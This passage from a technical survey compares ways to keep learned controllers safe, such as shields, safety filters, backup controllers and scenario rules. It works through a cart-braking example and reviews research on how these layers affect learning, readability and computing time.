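With a backup controller, the decision module has to store the last two actions and switch to the backup when the network proposes a third acceleration in a row. The safety proof hardly changes, because the backup never accelerates. But the backup brakes, even though coasting would satisfy the rule.

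A predictive safety filter needs a new condition on its plans that forbids three accelerations in a row, counting commands already carried out. If the commands are real numbers, this condition is harder for the solver than a simple limit, because any of the three commands can be the one that is not an acceleration.

### A brake that may fail once

Now suppose the engineers discover that one brake command in each run may fail and leave the speed unchanged. The failure does most harm at the first command, when the cart is moving fastest. From speed v, the cart then moves v cells without slowing down and needs another v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop. The safe distance becomes

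v + v(v − 1)/2 = v(v + 1)/2.

At speed 3, it rises from 3 cells to 6.

The engineer who maintains the shield can update it without deriving this formula, by changing the environment model so that at most one brake command can fail and running the program again. The algorithm then finds ten dangerous states while a failure is still possible, compared with four in the original model. After a failure the brakes are reliable, so only the original four states are dangerous.

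The author of the braking scenario has to find the new distance by hand, and it is easy to go wrong. The existing scenario blocks every action for which d < v′(v′ + 1)/2, where v′ is the speed after the action. This looks just like the new safe distance, so the author might conclude that the scenario needs no change. But the scenario uses the value of d before the cart moves. The cart first covers v′ cells and then needs v′(v′ + 1)/2 more, so the condition has to become

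forbidden = every action for which d < v′(v′ + 3)/2.

At d = 3 and v = 2, the old condition lets the cart coast to d = 1. If the next brake command fails, the cart moves two cells and crashes. At d = 3, the new condition allows only braking.

A model checker can expose the mistake if another scenario describes the cart's motion and the engineer adds the possible brake failure to it. Starting from d = 9 and v = 1, the checker finds the sequence "accelerate, coast, coast, coast, brake", in which the brake fails and the cart ends at d = −1. The scenario blocks every action when d is negative, so the checker reports a deadlock. The engineer then has to work out the new condition. That condition is stricter than necessary after a failure, so to match the shield, the scenario needs a second state that restores the old one.

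| Approach | New rule: never accelerate three times in a row | Changed world: one brake command may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | add a branch and a counter, and decide their order | derive the new distance and correct every branch that uses the old one |
| Backup controller | add a memory of recent actions to the decision module | derive the recoverable states again |
| Computed shield | add a formula and recompute | edit the model and recompute |
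| Predictive filter | add a condition on the plans | edit the prediction model so that plans allow for a failure |
| Scenarios | add a scenario and check for deadlocks | derive the new distance and edit the braking scenario |

Which approach is easier to update therefore depends on what changes. A new rule about the controller's actions is at least as easy to add with scenarios as with a shield. When the physics of the system changes, a shield or a predictive filter saves the engineer a derivation and any errors in it. Katz expects new rules to arise regularly, which is plausible for software such as DeepRM. Robots and vehicles also wear out, carry different loads and move to new places, so their engineers will face both kinds of change.

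### When a new scenario forces changes to old ones

The cart's new rule was easy to add because it depends only on past actions. Rules that depend on the network's current output need proxy events, and these caused Ashrov and Katz more trouble with each rule they added to Aurora. The rule for speeding up, added after the one for slowing down, needed another event and further edits to the same scenarios. They also had to decide which rule would take priority if both applied, and they chose the one for speeding up.

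Proxy events also make rules harder to remove. An engineer can undo the water tank's Stability rule by deleting one scenario, but deleting Aurora's slowing rule would stop the system from working, because no other scenario would forward the network's choice. The reports of these difficulties are stronger evidence because they come from people who favour the method.

Their remedy, the modifier scenario, let them restore the original events and replace Aurora's two rules with one scenario. By convention, a modifier may not select an event that another scenario blocks, so existing prohibitions stay in force. But slowing down and speeding up are separate behaviours, and an engineer who wants to change one now has to edit a scenario that contains both. The formal definition also assumes a single modifier for the whole program. As more rules depend on the network's output, that modifier could become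 as tangled as the ordinary code Katz criticised.

### Making a shield readable

An engineer can read a shield's specification, but the shield itself is often a long table of states and permitted actions. Such a table is hard to review and does not give the reason for a decision. Könighofer included shield representations that support "human-understandable explanations" among the topics of a 2026 lecture.

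A decision tree is one way to shorten the table. If the cart has at most nine free cells, there are 40 combinations of distance and speed. With three actions each, the full table has 120 entries. But the shield only needs to limit the new speed, and the limit depends only on d. A tree with three questions is enough for all the safe states:

| Question, asked in this order | Highest new speed if the answer is yes |
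|---|---|
| Is d at least 6? | 3 |
| Is d at least 3? | 2 |
| Is d at least 1? | 1 |

If all three answers are no, the new speed must be 0. When a brake failure is possible, the thresholds change from 6, 3 and 1 to 9, 5 and 2. A reviewer can compare the two trees and immediately see how the new model affects the cart. In a full table, the same change would be spread over many rows.

The cart is a favourable case because one number determines the limit. A shield for a robot among moving obstacles may need a tree too large to read. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues also did no better with decision trees than with formulas. A small tree makes it easy to look up what a shield permits in a given state, but a reader may still not foresee where a long series of permitted actions leads.

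Shields and scenarios can also explain a blocked action in different ways. A shield's calculation includes the harm that would follow, so at d = 3 and v = 2 a program could report that accelerating would bring the cart to the end of the track at speed 3, with no way to stop. A scenario engine could report which scenario blocked the action. The first explanation helps an engineer judge whether the decision was right, and the second helps the engineer find the rule to edit if it was wrong.

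### Specifications written by language models

People make many errors when they write temporal logic, so researchers have started to use language models to translate requirements from English into formulas. Often, the model proposes formulas and a person checks them. The person then has to translate only from formula to English, the direction in which Greenman and colleagues found fewer errors.

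Checking is still a weak point. A reviewer inclined to approve whatever they are shown may accept a wrong formula that looks right, and a language model's mistakes can look very plausible, as with the reversed rule about overdue telephone bills. Language models have also written scenarios, for Connect4 and Taki, but a scenario can misstate a requirement just as a formula can.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is right, so that they cannot simply approve the only candidate. They also recommend showing example runs next to each specification. Hurley and colleagues propose that a program could look for runs that barely satisfy the specification and show those to the reviewer.

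Suppose a language model translates the cart's acceleration rule but leaves out the G. A reviewer could easily approve the resulting formula, ¬(a ∧ X a ∧ XX a), at a glance. A program could then display a run that the formula allows, such as "coast, accelerate, accelerate, accelerate". Even a reviewer who knows no temporal logic can see that this run breaks the original rule.

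## What overriding costs in performance, learning and computing time

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safety filter does not lower the performance a controller can eventually reach. The paper presents this result against a common belief that safety filters hold a controller back and hinder its learning. Real safety layers can still slow learning and leave the controller dependent on them, and some take far more computing time than the controller itself.

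### Which action gets the credit

With a pre-shield, the system carries out the action the controller chose, so the reward is for that action. Könighofer and colleagues note that some widely used algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions.

A post-shield can distort what the network learns. Suppose the cart is at d = 3 and v = 2 and receives a reward for every step it stays on the track. The network proposes accelerating, but the shield brakes instead and the cart receives its reward. If the training program credits that reward to accelerating, the network learns to accelerate near the end of the track. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. They also suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one or with the controller's second choice,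 because other replacements may slow the controller's exploration.

Crediting the executed action does not suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn from the current network's own choices, and their updates use the probability the network gave each choice. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), they must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from other recorded actions, so they can record either the proposed or the executed action. But a network that learns only from executed actions may keep proposing unsafe ones, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks did.

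Projection has a related problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the highest safe steering value is 0.5, the filter changes proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.5. Both earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 0.6 was closer to the safe range. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, which would be four times as large for 0.9 as for 0.6. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none.

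Some training programs treat the filter as part of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed command. For proposals between 0.6 and 0.9, the command stays at 0.5, so this derivative is zero and the network receives no signal. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing did more harm with this approach than when the filter was treated as part of the environment. With a suitable penalty, however, treating the filter as part of the policy performed as well or better in a range of tasks.

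### Why a fixed shield does not prevent learning

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the system carries out when the network proposes a in state s. For the learner, the shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, with transition function

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, φ(s, a), s′)

and reward r(s, φ(s, a)). An algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process therefore converges on this one too. Könighofer and colleagues add the condition that the shield must not change over time, which rules out shields that are themselves still learning. The learner also needs any information that the shield remembers, such as how recently a valve changed. Otherwise the same observation and proposal could have different results.

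Convergence alone does not guarantee a good result. Oh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect filter, the best reward a filtered policy can earn equals the best reward a safe policy can earn without the filter. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the winning region. Every policy is safe when it runs through the filter, so none can earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward with or without it. The theorem assumes that training starts in the winning region and that the same filter stays on afterwards.

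It does not cover filters that are stricter than necessary, such as a Simplex layer with a crude backup, or the speed of learning, although Oh and colleagues' experiments give some evidence on the latter. They trained a simulated car on two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside four walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could then stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter, which relied on a network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without filters.

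With either filter, the car's final reward was at least as high as without one. The simulating filter also sped up learning on the circle, where an unfiltered car that tries to drive faster often hits a wall. It helped less in the other task, because the car could often reach the goal without going near an obstacle.

### Two drone demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect of pre-shields on a simulated delivery drone. The drone received a reward for reaching its target and a penalty for each collision, with or without a shield.

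In the first demonstration, the agent had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield's model treated the second drone as actively trying to collide with the agent. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the unshielded agent's training time. Avoiding the second drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield did this for the agent from the start. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

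The second demonstration had no other drone, but in each cell the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with three shielded agents, whose risk of crashing within 20 steps was limited to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a limit of 0.

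The routes help explain this result. The unshielded drone learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap where it was fairly likely to hit a building. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way around, which lowered its final reward. This does not contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, because even the best risk-free route is longer than the one through the gap.

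Könighofer and colleagues published these results as curves, with almost no exact figures. The reward also includes the penalty for crashing, so it does not measure delivery speed alone. The demonstration shows that allowing a small risk can be better than allowing none, but the suitable limit may differ between maps.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent may not learn to avoid crashes if a shield prevents them all during training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. Two of the agents trained with "informed" shields, which also penalized them for every blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

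| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, the kind of training made little difference. Without one, the agent trained without a shield did best, and the penalties closed only part of the gap. The researchers suggest that the informed shields penalized moves that might cause a crash several steps later, and that this danger was harder to learn than an actual crash. The table covers one agent per kind of training, but among agents with a more cautious reward, those trained with a shield also crashed more than the others when run without one.

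The effect was far larger for a group of simulated robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes training three robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter corrected their commands. When the researchers removed the filter, the robots that had learned with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes. The algorithm had overestimated the value of unsafe proposals because it credited them with the results of the filter's safe commands.

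Learning only from executed commands reduced the collision rate to 8.0%. But when Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 of these robots together, every episode had a collision, because the filter had kept crowded, dangerous situations out of the training data. They therefore added a step called distillation, in which they generated states where robots were about to collide, calculated the filter's response to each, and trained the network to imitate it. No robot had to enter these states during training.

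With distillation, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. If these episodes are treated as one sample, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. Robots with information about the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest settings, and the collision rate was also 7% in a crowded test with 16 robots.

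Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that if imitation errors make the network violate the barrier condition by at most ν, the barrier function h never falls below −ν/α. For example, suppose the earlier robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, with α = 0.5 per second. If it exceeds its speed limit by at most 0.1 metres per second, it comes no closer than 0.8 metres. The errors do not accumulate, because the speed limit falls as the robot approaches the wall.

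This gives a limit on the probability of a collision only if the generated states represent those that the robots actually meet. The proof works best for robots whose speed the controller sets directly. For robots that take acceleration commands, the proof includes an error term that can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with a safety filter and rewarded it for proposing safe actions. Their humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues tried this method on simulated robots controlled by acceleration commands, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but groups of three collided in 23% to 67%. They used a different learning algorithm from Yang and colleagues, which may have affected the comparison.

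A controller's dependence on its safety filter matters less if the filter can stay on after training, and training with the same filter then has an advantage. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers trained without a filter kept proposing unsafe actions when one was added, which made their motion oscillate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies with the filter they will use later, so that they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

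### Computing in advance or at every step

A program that computes a shield in advance, such as TempestPy, must examine every action in every state of its model and store the risks. Look-ups are quick in a small table, but Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, warn that they can cause significant delays in a huge database.

A safety filter needs no such table, but its optimization problem grows as more robots share a space. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter considers every pair of robots, which means 3 pairs in a team of three and 190 in a team of twenty. Its computing time rose from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, a third of the 50 milliseconds between commands. These times exclude collecting all the robots' positions in one place. The distilled network took 0.6 milliseconds per robot regardless of team size.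 Removing the filter therefore saves much computing time only in larger teams.

Online shielding divides the work differently, by analysing only the decisions that the agent is about to face. In Snake, a player chooses a direction at each crossing and cannot turn in between. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program does the following:

- It builds a small model of the next crossing, covering every move the other snake could make in the meantime.
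- For each available direction, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps.
- If the other snake makes a decision and there is enough time, it repeats the calculation with fewer possibilities.
- At the crossing, it blocks the directions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

The researchers timed 200 of these calculations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and near 30 steps it took minutes. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game with a 10-step horizon.

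Computing time grows exponentially with the horizon, but a short horizon may let the snake enter a place where every direction is dangerous. The researchers recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings. Since a calculation may still finish late, the agent must be able to wait.

The table compares some measured running times. They come from different tasks and computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

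| Safety layer | Work for each decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS rules for a language-model agent | compare stored facts | about 3 microseconds |
| Rodríguez and colleagues' shield | call a solver on a small specification | 0.157 milliseconds on average |
| Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, 20 robots | solve one optimization problem | 16.9 milliseconds |
| Online shield for Snake, 17 steps | build and analyse a model | under 1 second |

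### Calling the shield only where it is needed

Corsi and colleagues found that a shield can take much more computing time than the network it protects. Checking every action multiplied the computing time per episode by 31 to 40 for five agents in a simple two-dimensional world and by 4.4 to 4.8 for five robot navigation agents. In the two-dimensional world, the shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions. Each shield contained 1,000 formulas, and a shorter specification would have reduced these times.

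Verification-guided shielding avoids many of these checks. Before deployment, a program divides the network's possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate where the network behaves safely. A solver then tries to prove the network safe in each of these regions, and any region where it finds a counterexample is counted as unsafe. Another program merges the unsafe regions, which numbered about 60,000 on average, into fewer, larger ones that may include some safe inputs. While the system runs, it calls the shield only if the current input lies in a merged region.

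| | Two-dimensional world | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that call the shield | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time compared with no shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved compared with constant shielding | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The savings are large, but even the reduced shield took at least 13 times as long as the unprotected network in the first task. Proving the regions safe beforehand also takes time. For the two-dimensional world, it took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step for robot navigation and relied on the random samples, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

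The method also loses an advantage of ordinary shields, which work with any network. Its verified regions apply only to the network that was analyzed, so after retraining, engineers have to repeat the analysis before they can safely skip any checks.

### Missing measurements for scenarios

There appear to be no comparable running times for scenario layers around learned controllers. Synchronizing a few simple scenarios should be fast, but a solver call or a proxy event would add time. Researchers could measure the delay per decision as they add scenarios, and compare it with the delay of a shield that has the same rules and runs on the same computer.

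The effect on learning is also unclear. Yerushalmi and colleagues' scenario slowed Aurora's training, but it penalized actions instead of blocking them. A fixed set of blocking scenarios should allow learning to converge for the same reason a fixed shield does, provided the learner also receives the scenarios' current states. But if engineers keep adding rules after deployment, as Katz expects, each new rule changes the problem the network learned to solve. An experiment could add rules one at a time and measure how well the network performs its task after each one, with and without retraining.
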